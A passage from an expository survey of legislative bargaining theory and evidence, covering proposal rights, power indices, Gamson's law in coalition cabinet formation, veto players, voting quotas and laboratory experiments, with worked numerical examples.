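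Montero shows that, under proportional recognition, payoffs are proportional exactly when the winning coalitions with the fewest votes can be assigned probabilities that make every party equally likely to be in the one that forms. In the example with L, each pair containing L can have probability 1/5 and the three small parties together 2/5, which puts every party in the winning coalition 60% of the time. With 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, this is impossible. Any coalition that includes the largest party but not the smallest also includes a middle party, so the middle parties must be in winning coalitions more often than the smallest.

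The condition can be sensitive to small changes in the number of parties. With five parties holding five votes each, nine parties holding one vote each and a quota of 20, a large party expects about 5.6 times as much as a small one. Adding or removing one small party brings the ratio back to five, the same as the ratio of their votes.

Montero checked the voting weights behind 378 governments in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001. The condition held for 69% of them, from 28% in Italy to 100% in Australia and Austria. When it fails, the smallest parties often lose most. For example, if six parties have 5, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes and the quota is nine, the largest party can expect about 12 times as much as one of the smallest, although it has only five times as many votes.

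The differences between the measures shrink in large bodies where no member has a large share of the votes. *The nucleolus of large majority games* (2014) proves that in such bodies the ratio between two members' nucleolus shares approaches the ratio between their votes, and cites similar results for the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index. The choice of measure therefore matters most in small councils and in parliaments with few parties.

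### Choosing who may propose

Since recognition affects payoffs, an index can be tested by using it as the recognition probabilities. Montero (2006), in *Noncooperative foundations of the nucleolus in majority games*, calls an index self-confirming if the resulting expected payoffs equal the index. The nucleolus is self-confirming, but the Shapley value and other common indices are not. If L proposes with probability one half, its Shapley–Shubik index, it still expects 40 units, not 50.

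This is a good argument for the nucleolus when parties divide money, but with 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, the nucleolus gives the smallest party nothing, even though that party's vote can decide the outcome. In the bargaining model, the party would expect nothing only if it never got to propose.

Kalandrakis (2006), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, proves the much more general result that for any division of expected payoffs, some set of recognition probabilities produces it. This holds for any discount factors and any voting rule under which adding members to a winning coalition leaves it winning. In an example from the 2004 working version, one of three members can pass any proposal alone, and the others can pass nothing without this member's vote. This member is also the most patient, with a δ of 0.75 against 0.25 for the others, but expects only a ninth of the total if the others make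 about 97% of the proposals.

Proposal rights can in principle produce any division, but the required probabilities can be extreme. Suppose that δ is 0.99 and the three small parties share equally whatever chances L doesn't have. L would have to propose less than 0.2% of the time to expect only 10 units, and about 86% of the time to expect 80. Anywhere between 1% and 49%, it expects 40 units, because a change in its chances is offset by a change in how often the small parties invite it. A moderate change in proposal rights may therefore have no effect among patient parties.

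Parties may also spend money or effort to win the right to propose. In a simple contest, each party's chance of proposing equals its share of total spending. Five identical, very patient parties dividing 100 units would spend about 67 units in total under majority rule. Under unanimity they would spend almost nothing, because a proposer would get hardly more than anyone else.

In *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024) ask which rules an organisation should choose if it benefits from this effort, for instance because managers work harder to win promotion. They find that letting the winner decide alone is always optimal, provided the organisation can also adjust the contest to favour some members. This holds even if the organisation cares only about giving members equal chances to propose. In the five-member example, total effort would rise to 80. If members spend the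 money on lobbying that benefits nobody else, the same reasoning favours unanimity.

### Knowing who will propose next

The timing of proposal rights can matter even more than how often each party gets them. In the two-round example at the start, A could keep all 100 units because everyone knew that B would propose last. In *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) show that the first proposer can take everything even without a last round. This happens in every stationary equilibrium if members can always rule out at least q colleagues as the next proposer, where q is the quota. Announcing each proposer one round ahead meets this condition.

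To see why, let m be the smallest share of the total that any proposer keeps in equilibrium. The next proposer will keep at least m, so the other members can expect at most 1 − m between them. The current proposer picks its q − 1 partners from members who won't propose next and gives them at most δ(1 − m) in total. It therefore keeps at least 1 − δ(1 − m), which is more than m unless m is 1. Since m is the smallest share any proposer keeps, it must be 1.

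The result also applies to unequal votes. If the four parties in the running example know who will propose next, the first proposer can win a majority without giving anything away. When L is next, a small proposer can rely on the votes of the other two small parties. When a small party is next, another small proposer can rely on L, which expects nothing from waiting. L's expected payoff therefore equals its chance of proposing first, which is 40 if recognition is proportional to votes but only 25 if recognition is equal. With equal recognition, L's extra vote no longer helps it.

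Unanimity prevents this, because the proposer can't leave out the next proposer. With a fixed rotation of proposers, patient parties divide the total almost equally under unanimity, while the first proposer takes everything under majority rule. The majority-rule result also depends on the next proposer being unable to make binding promises. If the next proposer could commit to sharing, other parties would have a reason to reject the current proposal.

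Ali and colleagues suggest that publishing the order of business could unintentionally concentrate power, and that predictability may help explain the influence of committee chairs in Congress. But in the three-round laboratory games at Irvine, such information made little difference to the first proposer's share. The theory requires members to vote for proposals that give them nothing, which experimental subjects rarely do.

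### One agenda setter and a deadline

Sometimes the same person makes every proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study an agenda setter who needs majority support but can make several proposals in turn. A proposal that passes becomes the default unless a later one replaces it, and only the default after the last round takes effect. Both the setter and the voters look ahead, and the setter can't commit to future proposals.

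Suppose that there are three rounds and that three voters, B, C and D, start with 40, 30 and 30 units. In each round, the setter proposes the division it likes best among those that two voters prefer to the current default:

| Default | Setter | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| After round 1 | about 40 | 0 | just over 30 | just over 30 |
| After round 2 | about 70 | a token amount | just over 30 | 0 |
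| After round 3 | almost 100 | a slightly larger token | 0 | a token amount |

D votes for the first proposal even though it will end up with almost nothing. If D and another voter rejected it, the setter would still have two rounds, enough to leave D with nothing. B also supports the proposal, because its small final share is slightly larger if the proposal passes. Only C would gain from stopping the sequence, but its one vote is not enough to do so.

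Ali and colleagues prove that, under simple majority rule, three rounds are enough for the setter to get its favourite policy whenever it can transfer benefits between voters. Without transfers, enough rounds guarantee the setter its favourite policy only if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. The deadline is essential, because in earlier models they cite, where talks can continue indefinitely, the chance to reconsider severely limits the setter's power. The setter therefore does better with a few rounds than with either one round or no limit. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo found that when different members make the proposals, the last proposer can have just as much power.

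### Unequal votes in the laboratory

In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) tested whether people respond to the number of votes or to what those votes can achieve. Groups of three divided $30 by majority rule. In some games each player had 33 votes, and in others two players had 45 and the third had 9. Any two players could win together in either case, so the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts that the proposer will keep two thirds in both. Gamson's law, under which coalition partners share in proportion to the votes they contribute, predicts that a player with 45 votes will keep five sixths when dividing with the player who has 9.

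Among experienced players, proposers kept 55% on average with equal votes. With unequal votes, they kept 51% when everyone was equally likely to propose and 52% when the chance of proposing was proportional to votes. At first, players with 45 votes asked for slightly more than the player with 9, but this difference disappeared with experience in the games where everyone was equally likely to propose. The extra votes therefore brought little or no advantage in themselves. Proposers still got much less than two thirds, partly because players often rejected offers only slightly above a third.

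The choice of partners also changed in the predicted direction. With recognition proportional to votes, the player with 9 votes proposes only one time in eleven, so the others must invite that player more often to keep expected payoffs equal. If the two larger players behave alike, the predicted rate of inviting the smallest player is 90%. Experienced players with 45 votes included the smallest player in 77% of their proposals and the other large player in 47%, with some proposals including both. These games had only 15 experienced players, so the exact rates are uncertain.

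The experiment also shows how data from real governments could mislead. When Frechette and colleagues regressed each player's share on its share of the coalition's votes, they found a clear positive relationship, apparently in line with Gamson's law. But a simulation in which everyone followed the Baron–Ferejohn equilibrium produced a similar relationship. Players with more votes proposed more often, and proposers got larger shares, so shares rose with votes even though an extra vote had no value of its own.

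### What power indices are for

Part of the dispute over indices comes from using "power" to mean two things. Felsenthal and Machover, as Snyder and colleagues mention, distinguish I-power, the ability to change an outcome, from P-power, the share of a prize that a member can expect. The bargaining results above concern P-power. Designers of a voting body may care more about I-power, because they don't yet know what the body will vote on or who will agree with whom.

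The Banzhaf index suits that purpose. If every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely, L's vote decides the result in six of the eight ways the small parties can vote, or 75% of the time. A small party's vote decides it 25% of the time. L has three times as much influence as a small party over yes-or-no decisions, but can expect only twice as much money when the parties divide a budget. A designer who wants influence to be proportional to population would need different voting weights for these two kinds of body.

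Critics point out that a member's power index can rise even as its share of the votes falls. When the European Community expanded in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the Council's votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its Banzhaf index rose from zero to 0.016. Snyder and colleagues see this as a possible flaw in the index, since in their model Luxembourg's expected payoff falls from 4.8 to 3.5 units. But Montero, in *Bargaining in weighted majority games*, finds that bargaining payoffs can show the same paradox in other cases.

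A more serious objection is that indices ignore who makes proposals. Kalandrakis raises it against their use in court cases and in designing European institutions. The assumption that all voting patterns are equally likely also becomes hard to defend once members' alliances or interests are known. An index can still reveal a fault in the rules before anyone knows those interests. Luxembourg's score of zero in the original Council was correct, because no combination of votes by the other five countries could have made its vote decisive.

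## How coalition governments divide cabinet posts

Data on coalition cabinets can be used to test how much the right to propose helps a party. When no party has a majority, several parties often govern together and divide the ministries, and both their seats and their ministries are on public record. In models where one party proposes the division, the party charged with forming the government, called the formateur, should do much better than its partners. For decades, the evidence seemed to show no such advantage.

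The evidence seemed to support a simpler rule. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition members expect shares proportional to the resources they contribute. Political scientists treated seats as the resource and ministries as the payoff, and called the result Gamson's law. Under this law, a party that supplies a third of the coalition's seats should get a third of its ministries, whether or not it is the formateur.

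### Two predictions for the same cabinet

The table compares the formateur's share of the ministries under Gamson's law with its share under Baron and Ferejohn's closed rule when parties are very patient. It covers two parliaments, the one in which L has two votes and three small parties have one each, and Kalai's, in which three parties have 49, 38 and 12 seats.

| Parliament | Formateur | Partner | Gamson's law | Closed rule |
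|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | Small party | L | 33% | 60% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | L | Small party | 67% | 80% |
| 49, 38, 12 | Party with 49 | Party with 12 | 80% | 67% |
| 49, 38, 12 | Party with 12 | Party with 49 | 20% | 67% |

Under Gamson's law, a party's share of cabinet posts depends on its share of the coalition's seats, regardless of which party proposes the government. In the closed-rule model, seats matter only when they change which coalitions can win, so a large formateur in Kalai's parliament gets less than Gamson's law predicts. The two predictions differ most when a small party leads a coalition with a larger one.

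### The early tests

Browne and Franklin (1973), in *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies*, compared parties' shares of ministries with their shares of the coalition's seats in thirteen postwar democracies and found them roughly proportional. Schofield and Laver (1985), in *Bargaining Theory and Portfolio Payoffs in European Coalition Governments 1945–1983*, found that this proportional rule, known as Gamson's law, was the best predictor in only five of twelve countries, mostly ones with less fragmented party systems. In highly fragmented systems, a cooperative solution called the bargaining set did better. It includes only divisions in which a party can meet every objection against it with a counter-objection.

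The usual test is a regression of each party's share of ministries on its share of the coalition's seats. *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues, 2003) reports one based on 682 observations of governing parties in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001. Each extra percentage point of seats brought 0.79 points of ministries, and the regression explained 87% of the variation. Being formateur added 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Exact proportionality would give a slope of 1, so the lower slope means small parties got more than their share and large parties less.

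These counts treat all ministries as equally valuable. If formateurs take the best posts, a simple count hides part of their advantage. Browne and Frendreis, in *Allocating Coalition Payoffs by Conventional Norm*, found that proportionality also held for the more desirable posts in 132 governments. In 2001 Warwick and Druckman weighted posts by importance, using rankings from a survey by Laver and Hunt. Shares stayed roughly proportional to seats, but the weighting revealed a noticeable formateur advantage.

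A party's share of the cabinet depends on how much weight the prime minister's office is given. If two parties hold eight posts each, including the premiership, and that post counts as three ordinary ones, the shares are 56% and 44% rather than 50% each. Weighting can also explain part of the small-party bonus. Democratic Audit's *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries* (2016) describes a measure of each post's importance in French governments between 1959 and 2014. With posts weighted this way, parties' shares of the cabinet matched their shares of seats almost one for one, and the bonus nearly disappeared. Small French parties seem to have received more posts than their seats warranted, but less important ones.

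### Voting weights in place of seats

Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that the earlier tests measured bargaining strength wrongly. The closed-rule model uses voting weights rather than seat counts, and all three parties in Kalai's parliament have equal voting weights. The model also measures each party's weight as a share of the whole parliament's total, including the opposition's.

In the parliament with L, a formateur's share of cabinet posts should exceed its share of the voting weight by 0.4. A small party should get 0.6 instead of 0.2, and L should get 0.8 instead of 0.4. Averaged over the parliaments in the data, the predicted bonus is about 45 percentage points, and the slope of cabinet share on voting weight is 1. Gamson's law, restated in voting weights, implies no bonus and a slope of nearly 2, because a governing party's share of the coalition is nearly twice its share of the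 parliament.

| Measure of party strength | Slope | Formateur bonus | Bonus if the prime minister counts as three posts | Variation explained, all posts equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the coalition's seats | 0.79 | 1 point | 13 points | 87% |
| Share of all seats | 1.09 | 7 points | 19 points | 78% |
| Share of all voting weight | 1.12 | 15 points | 25 points | 72% |

When party size is measured by voting weight, the formateur's bonus is worth about two ministries in an average cabinet of 15. A party's share of posts rises with its voting weight at close to the rate the closed-rule model predicts, but the bonus is a third of the predicted size, or a little over half if the premiership counts as three posts. In the regression, every partner also gets about one ministry more than the model predicts. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that a formateur may have to overpay because it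 can't split a ministry, or that a norm of fairness guarantees each partner a post.

The table also contains evidence against their preferred measure, voting weight. They regard seats as an imprecise stand-in for it, but shares of all seats explain more of the variation than shares of all voting weight.

### Was the bonus real?

The sharpest disagreement concerns parliaments where any two of three parties can form a majority. In the 36 such cases, formateurs received 63% of the ministries on average, close to the 67% that the closed-rule model predicts. Ansolabehere and colleagues treat this as evidence against Gamson's law, which predicts an even split if it is stated in voting weights.

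However, the law also fits this average when it is stated in seats. The three parties held an average of 44%, 39% and 12% of the seats. Under the law, the largest party would get 53% of the ministries in a coalition with the second and 79% in a coalition with the third. Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu plotted the individual governments in *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation* and found that shares of ministries followed shares of seats instead of clustering at two thirds and one third. Formateurs and partners of the same size did equally well.

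Large parties are so often formateurs that it is hard to separate the effect of proposing from the effect of size, and the data contain few of the cases that would best distinguish the theories. The largest party was formateur in 72% of the 36 governments, the second largest in 25%, and the smallest in only one. Across all the parliaments, the party that led the previous government had a better chance of leading the next. The overlap between proposing and size also largely explains why regressions on the data from Frechette and colleagues' laboratory experiment seemed to support Gamson's law, even though extra votes in themselves brought players little or no advantage.

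Ansolabehere and colleagues checked whether the formateur bonus they found was just an advantage of being the largest party. When they left out governments led by the largest party, the bonus was still 14 points. But they still used voting weights, so the check does not rule out that formateurs gained because they had more seats than partners with the same weight.

Laver and colleagues also question how researchers identify the formateur. After the German election of 2005, Gerhard Schröder and Angela Merkel both insisted on becoming chancellor, and a contemporary news archive did not clearly show who had the right to propose. In the standard data, the party coded as formateur is so often the eventual prime minister's party that researchers seem to have inferred the formateur from the outcome. The premiership is then both part of the payoff and the evidence for who proposed. Such coding can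 miss a party that proposed first, demanded too much and lost its chance.

The closed-rule model also predicts minimum winning coalitions, but only 143 of the 329 governments that Laver and colleagues examined were of this kind.

### Models that predict proportional shares

In Morelli's demand bargaining model (1999), no proposer controls the whole division. Parties take turns demanding a share, and parties that together hold a majority can form a coalition if their demands add up to no more than the total. If L demands 80% of the ministries, a small partner can get only 20%, but it could get a third by governing with the other two small parties instead. L can therefore demand at most two thirds, which is its share under Gamson's law.

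The two predictions differ for Kalai's parliament. Demand bargaining makes shares proportional to voting weights, which are equal for a party with 49 seats and one with 12, so the two would split the ministries equally. In the three-party governments, formateurs averaged well over half the ministries, which is evidence against this prediction. Laver and colleagues also note that Montero and Vidal-Puga have questioned some of Morelli's central results.

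Carroll and Cox (2007), in *The Logic of Gamson's Law*, study pacts that parties make before an election. Suppose the party with 12 seats could win three more by campaigning harder. Its voting weight would stay the same, so ordinary bargaining would give it no extra ministries. But if its allies promise ministries in proportion to seats, it has a reason to campaign harder. Unlike the others, this model predicts that shares of ministries will follow seats more closely when the partners campaigned under a pact.

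In *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* (2021), Cox drops the assumption that each party acts as a bloc. Anyone whose defection would end the coalition's majority, including a faction within a party, must be part of the negotiations, and nobody has a built-in advantage. If a coalition has 51 of 100 members, one defector can bring it down. A party with 34 of those members then has more people to satisfy than a partner with 17, even if the two parties have equal voting weights.

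Cox's model predicts that a party's share of ministries is a weighted average of its share of the coalition's seats and an equal share for every party in the cabinet. Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025), in *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation*, estimate a weight of 0.76 on seat share and 0.25 on the equal share for postwar Western Europe. In a two-party cabinet where the prime minister's party has 80% of the coalition's seats, their estimates imply that it gets about 72% of the ministries and its partner, with 20% of the seats, gets 28%. The model therefore accounts for both rough proportionality and the small-party bonus.

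Martin and Vanberg (2020), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, argue that the visible parts of a coalition deal may be a poor guide to which party had more bargaining power. Voters can count ministries, so a leader who accepts less than a proportional share may look weak. Parties can instead divide ministries in proportion to their seats and make the remaining trade-offs over policy, where they are harder to see. If they are right, a formateur's advantage should appear in policy concessions even when it gets no extra ministries, a prediction that data on ministries alone can't test.

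Another possibility is that parties bargain away the bonus when they choose the formateur. A party that wants to lead can promise the parties that back it part of what it would gain. Bassi's model (2013) makes the choice of formateur part of the negotiations and also predicts proportional shares. If this explains proportionality, a bonus should survive where an outsider, such as a head of state, chooses the formateur without regard to the parties' promises.

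### New methods and a wider set of countries

A cabinet has a fixed number of ministries, so when one party gets more, another gets less. In a two-party cabinet, one party's share determines the other's, but a standard regression treats the two as separate pieces of evidence. *Refining Gamson* (Martin and Vanberg 2026) instead analyses the logarithms of the ratios between parties' shares. For example, if one partner has four times as many seats as the other and the slope between the log ratios is 0.75, it will get about 2.8 times as many ministries, or 74% of the total.

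*A Bocconi study challenges the “law” governing the distribution of power*, from Bocconi University, covers 910 parties in 308 governments across 16 democracies. On average, a 4% increase in a party's seat share brings only about 3% more ministries. For a party of average size, this is not far below the slopes of about 0.8 in older estimates. The variation between governments is probably the more important finding. The division of ministries was significantly less proportional than conventional estimates imply in 148 governments, and more proportional in 17. An earlier theory, in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Gamson's Law* (Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason, 2013), attributes such variation to how uncertain and complex the negotiations are.

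Bormann and colleagues ask whether the bonus is missing only in the countries researchers usually study. They compare the standard sample, 14 Western European countries since the war, with three other samples. The bonus is the share of ministries the prime minister's party gets beyond what its strength predicts, in percentage points. The last column measures strength by the Banzhaf index instead of seats and uses somewhat fewer observations.

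| Sample | Coalition governments | Slope on seats | Bonus, using seats | Bonus, using the Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Western European countries, postwar | 344 | 0.83 | −2 | 10 |
| 57 other democracies, postwar | 476 | 0.84 | 6 | 18 |
| 22 European democracies, 1919–1939 | 285 | 0.57 | 13 | 22 |
| 26 Indian states | 111 | 0.81 | 9 | 20 |

The choice between seats and voting power changes the estimate by roughly ten points in every sample, which explains much of the earlier dispute. But with either measure, the bonus is smallest in the 14 countries where researchers built and tested most of their theories. *Gamson going global*, which covers 97 countries from 1966 to 2019 and includes presidential systems, also finds that the law works poorly outside its original setting.

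Most studies take the government that formed as given and examine how it divided the posts. Cutler and colleagues (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*, object that parties negotiate who joins the government and how to divide the posts at the same time. Bormann and colleagues estimate the two together and find that the prime minister's party has an advantage even in the 14 Western European countries, though a smaller one than elsewhere.

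Another of Bormann and colleagues' checks is unreliable. They repeat the analysis without minority coalitions, which were most common in interwar Europe, because bargaining models usually apply to majority governments. But the interwar results they report for this check duplicate those for the 57 other postwar democracies, including the sample size, which is larger than the whole interwar sample. The main interwar estimate is therefore less secure than it looks.

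Between the wars, the prime minister's party received a bonus of about 15 points in the countries in the standard sample that had coalition governments. If this finding holds, it poses a problem for most explanations of proportionality. Lasting national customs can't easily explain why the bonus later disappeared in the same countries, and the samples from the two periods don't differ consistently in their electoral rules, number of parties or size of parliament. Pre-election pacts or closer scrutiny by voters might account for the change, but testing this would require comparable records of pacts and policy concessions from both periods.

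## Required majorities, vetoes and holdouts

A coalition government usually needs the support of only a majority in parliament, but many other bodies require more. NATO and the World Trade Organization need every member's consent for important decisions, and so does the European Union on foreign policy and taxation. In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the choice of how many votes to require as a trade-off between external costs and decision costs. External costs are the losses people suffer from decisions made without their consent. Requiring more votes reduces these costs because a proposer can ignore fewer people, but it raises decision costs, the time and effort it takes to reach agreement.

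A simple illustration shows how quickly agreement can become harder. Suppose the proposer offers everyone a share, and each responder accepts with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that the proposal passes is then:

| Parties | Simple majority | All but one | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 99% | 81% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 89% | 53% |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 55% | 21% |

External costs, by contrast, fall as the required majority rises. In the closed-rule model with seven parties, three get nothing under simple majority, one gets nothing if the quota is six, and all get something under unanimity.

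If the proposer offers shares to only as many partners as it needs, the chance under simple majority rule falls to 73% with seven parties and 43% with 16.

The illustration also assumes that the quota doesn't affect what people accept. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, members of larger groups voted yes more often under unanimity, which partly offset the difficulty of reaching agreement. But a party that knows its vote is essential also has a reason to demand more. Buchanan and Tullock favoured a rule close to unanimity, while Rae and Taylor defended simple majority a few years later, as Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020) recount in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*. Which side is right depends largely on how the quota changes the parties' demands.

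### One party with a veto

Some bodies give a veto to only a few members, such as the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Suppose parties V, A and B are dividing 100 units under the closed rule, and only V has a veto. Each party is equally likely to propose, and a proposal needs two votes, including V's.

A version with a deadline, in which delay does not reduce the value of a share, shows where V's advantage comes from. In the last round, as in the game without a veto, each party expects 33.3 before the proposer is drawn. If A or B proposes in the round before that, it must offer V the 33.3 V could get by waiting, so A and B together keep the 66.7 they could expect from waiting. But if V proposes, it needs only one of them, so it gives that party 33.3 and keeps the 33.3 the other could have expected, in addition to its own.

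V proposes one time in three, and when it does, it takes half of what A and B together expect to receive. Each extra round therefore reduces their combined expectation by a sixth. V expects 33 units with one round, 44 with two, 54 with three and 87 with ten.

Without a deadline, patience has the same effect because it lets V wait through more rounds. V's expected share is (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ), which is 43% when δ is 0.5, 73% when it is 0.9 and 84% when it is 0.95. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, credits Winter's 1996 article with the general result that the share of the parties without a veto falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

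In *Voting And Vetoing*, Winter (1994) considered two ways to limit this power: setting a deadline and adding members without a veto. In the example, a limit of three rounds would hold V to 54 units. Adding members is less helpful to the existing members without a veto. In a committee of seven with one veto player, a quota of four and a δ of 0.95, V's expected share falls from 84 to 64 units because V has to wait longer for its turn to propose. But six members divide the remaining 36, so each expects 6 units, down from 8 in the committee of three.

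Kagel, Sung and Winter tested the theory on three-person committees in *Veto power in committees* (2010). The money the committees were dividing shrank by 5% or 50% after a failed proposal, according to the *Dissertation abstract* that describes the design. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without one. Players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players.

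The delays were worst when waiting cost little. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* explains that most of them occurred because members without a veto could not get their own proposals passed at once. The three-party formula suggests why. When delay costs 50%, a proposer without a veto can keep 79 units and give V 21. When it costs 5%, the proposer must give V 80 and keep only 20, which is a large concession to a member who isn't proposing. Veto players who proposed got more than other proposers, though less than the theory predicts. In a further treatment that separated the two kinds of power, a veto was worth more than the right to propose.

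### A veto over the status quo

Patience has a different effect when the parties divide a new 100 units every year and last year's division stays in force if they can't agree. Nunnari adds a veto player to this repeated game, which Kalandrakis had studied without one.

Suppose the parties care only about the current year, and last year's division was 40 for V and 30 each for A and B. When V proposes, it can keep 70, give A 30 and leave B with nothing. B then has nothing to lose, so the next time V proposes, B will let it take all 100.

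If A is patient, it will want more than 30 for its vote in the first step, because a larger share for V now weakens A's position in later years. Nunnari finds an equilibrium in which V's share still approaches 100, but more slowly when the parties are more patient. Patience therefore partly protects the other parties here, although it reduces their shares in a single division.

In this equilibrium V sometimes accepts a smaller share for a while. If A and B both have substantial shares, V may support a proposal by A that takes a little from V and a lot from B, because V can then win B's vote with a small share when it next proposes. V's share still grows if it has fewer chances to propose, but more slowly. If V never proposes, it can't improve on its starting share.

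In Nunnari's laboratory version, the veto player's share rose gradually, and faster in less patient committees. Only divisions that gave the veto player most of the money were stable. But this result may depend on the money being finely divisible. Nunnari describes a model by Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin in which three patient members allocate indivisible objects. In that model, the stable divisions give the two members without a veto equal amounts, and those members protect each other from losing what they have.

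### When it pays to wait

In all these models, delay is wasteful. But a group may do better to wait if the amount to divide could grow, and Eraslan and Merlo (2002) show that majority rule can then lead it to agree too soon.

Agranov and colleagues tested this with a game in which three people have 24 units to divide. After each round without agreement, there is a 20% chance that everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, the next budget is equally likely to be 24 or 48. A group that always holds out for 48 gets 32 units on average, counting the risk of breakdown, so it should not settle for 24.

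Under unanimity, a proposer would refuse to settle for 24. Each member can expect 10.7 from waiting, so the proposer would have to give the other two 21.3 in total and would keep only 2.7.

Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote. It could pay 10.7 for that vote and keep 13.3, which is more than it would expect from waiting. But all three can foresee that any proposer will settle for a small budget, so waiting is worth only 9.6 to each of them, and a partner will accept that amount. The group gives up an expected 32 units to take 24, of which the proposer keeps 14.4, one partner gets 9.6 and the third member gets nothing.

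Majority rule causes this problem only when the possible gain is moderate. If the larger budget is 96 instead of 48, each member can expect 21.3 from waiting. A proposer who paid that much for a vote would keep only 2.7, so the proposer waits under either rule.

The experiment involved 288 students at the University of California, San Diego. They could chat before each proposal, and proposers could pass. Groups under unanimity rule did at least as well as groups under majority rule in every version of the game, and they rarely delayed when there was nothing to gain. Nearly half of the premature agreements that unanimity prevented were stopped by a single no vote when the larger budget was 48, and more than three quarters were when it was 96.

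These results support unanimity, though not quite for the reason the theory gives. Unanimity's advantage was clearest when the larger budget was 96, even though in equilibrium groups should then wait under either rule. Some majorities evidently took the small budget when even they would have gained by waiting, and unanimity let the third member stop them. The chat may also have helped, since Agranov and Tergiman found that communication removes much of the delay under unanimity.

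Higher quotas can also improve how a group spends its money. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes a study by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey in which five members repeatedly divided a budget between private payments and a lasting public good. They invested more in the public good when a proposal needed three votes than when one person decided, and more still when it needed all five. With a higher quota, the proposer must consider more members' interest in the public good. Vetoes, however, can make it harder for a group to experiment optimally with risky reforms. According to *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, a committee without veto players can do so if its members can redistribute even small amounts, but one with veto players needs larger transfers.

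### When a better fallback hurts

Parties often differ in what they would get if talks collapsed. A party with a good fallback can demand more under unanimity, but under majority rule the others may exclude it and make a deal with parties that will accept less.

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, give an example with three parties and 100 units to divide. If a proposal fails, talks have a one-in-three chance of breaking down, in which case C gets 50 and A and B get nothing. Agreement therefore creates a surplus of 50. Under unanimity, each party expects its breakdown payoff plus a third of the surplus, which is 16.7 each for A and B and 66.7 for C.

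Under majority rule, A and B will each accept 25 units, but C will accept no less than 33.3. A and B therefore propose deals with each other and leave C out. C gets something only when it proposes, so its expected share is 25 units, compared with 37.5 each for A and B. C's fallback of 50 helps it little, because the other two agree before talks can break down.

Majority rule can lead to an agreement that everyone likes less than a breakdown. Suppose three parties are dividing 100 units and each would get 70 from a breakdown, but the chance of one after a failed proposal is only 10%. If they expect to agree in the next round, refusing is worth 0.9 × 33.3 + 0.1 × 70 = 37. The proposer then offers one partner 37 and keeps 63, and both vote yes. The partner would rather have 70, but it can't bring about a breakdown by itself. In another equilibrium, all proposals fail until talks break down.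 Miller and colleagues prove that under unanimity the parties never make an agreement worth less in total than a breakdown.

The experiment used 240 students in Bilbao, with 100 tokens to divide and a one-in-three chance of breakdown after each failed proposal. The table lists average payoffs in the order of the fallbacks.

| Fallbacks | Rule | Predicted payoffs | Observed payoffs | First proposals that passed |
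|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 30% |
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 | 78% |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 38% |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 | 79% |

A high fallback clearly helped a player under unanimity. Under majority rule, it reduced the player's chance of being in the coalition. When the two responders had different fallbacks, 85% of the offers to a single partner went to the one with the lower fallback. But the loss in average payoff was small, partly because about a third of proposals included everyone, and it was statistically significant only for players with a fallback of 60.

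Groups did worse under unanimity than under majority rule in these games. Even with equal fallbacks of 20, only 46% of first proposals passed under unanimity, compared with 77% under majority rule. With unequal fallbacks, groups averaged about 84 tokens under unanimity and 95 under majority rule. Proposers seem to have been reluctant to depart far enough from equal shares. They offered a responder with a fallback of 60 only 51 tokens on average. Players with that fallback averaged 58.7 tokens overall, slightly less than the 60 they could have secured by rejecting every proposal.

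Some refusals were not sensible either. Players with a fallback of zero lost substantially, on average, when they cast the only vote against a proposal. Miller and colleagues point out that no subgame-perfect equilibrium can explain this, even one with history-dependent strategies. A lone objector under unanimity could have ended the game by accepting, so nobody could have punished that choice afterwards.

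### Public commitments

If a good fallback is an advantage under unanimity, parties without one have a reason to look tough another way. Thomas Schelling observed in the 1950s that a government can strengthen its position in international talks by making public statements that leave it no room to concede. Miettinen and Vanberg add this tactic to Baron and Ferejohn's model in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (2024; published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2025).

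At the start of each round, every party publicly commits to reject any share below a level it chooses. A commitment holds with probability ρ and otherwise fails, perhaps because new evidence gives a government an excuse to back down. Everyone sees which commitments held. A random draw then picks a proposer, and the parties vote. Commitments last only one round.

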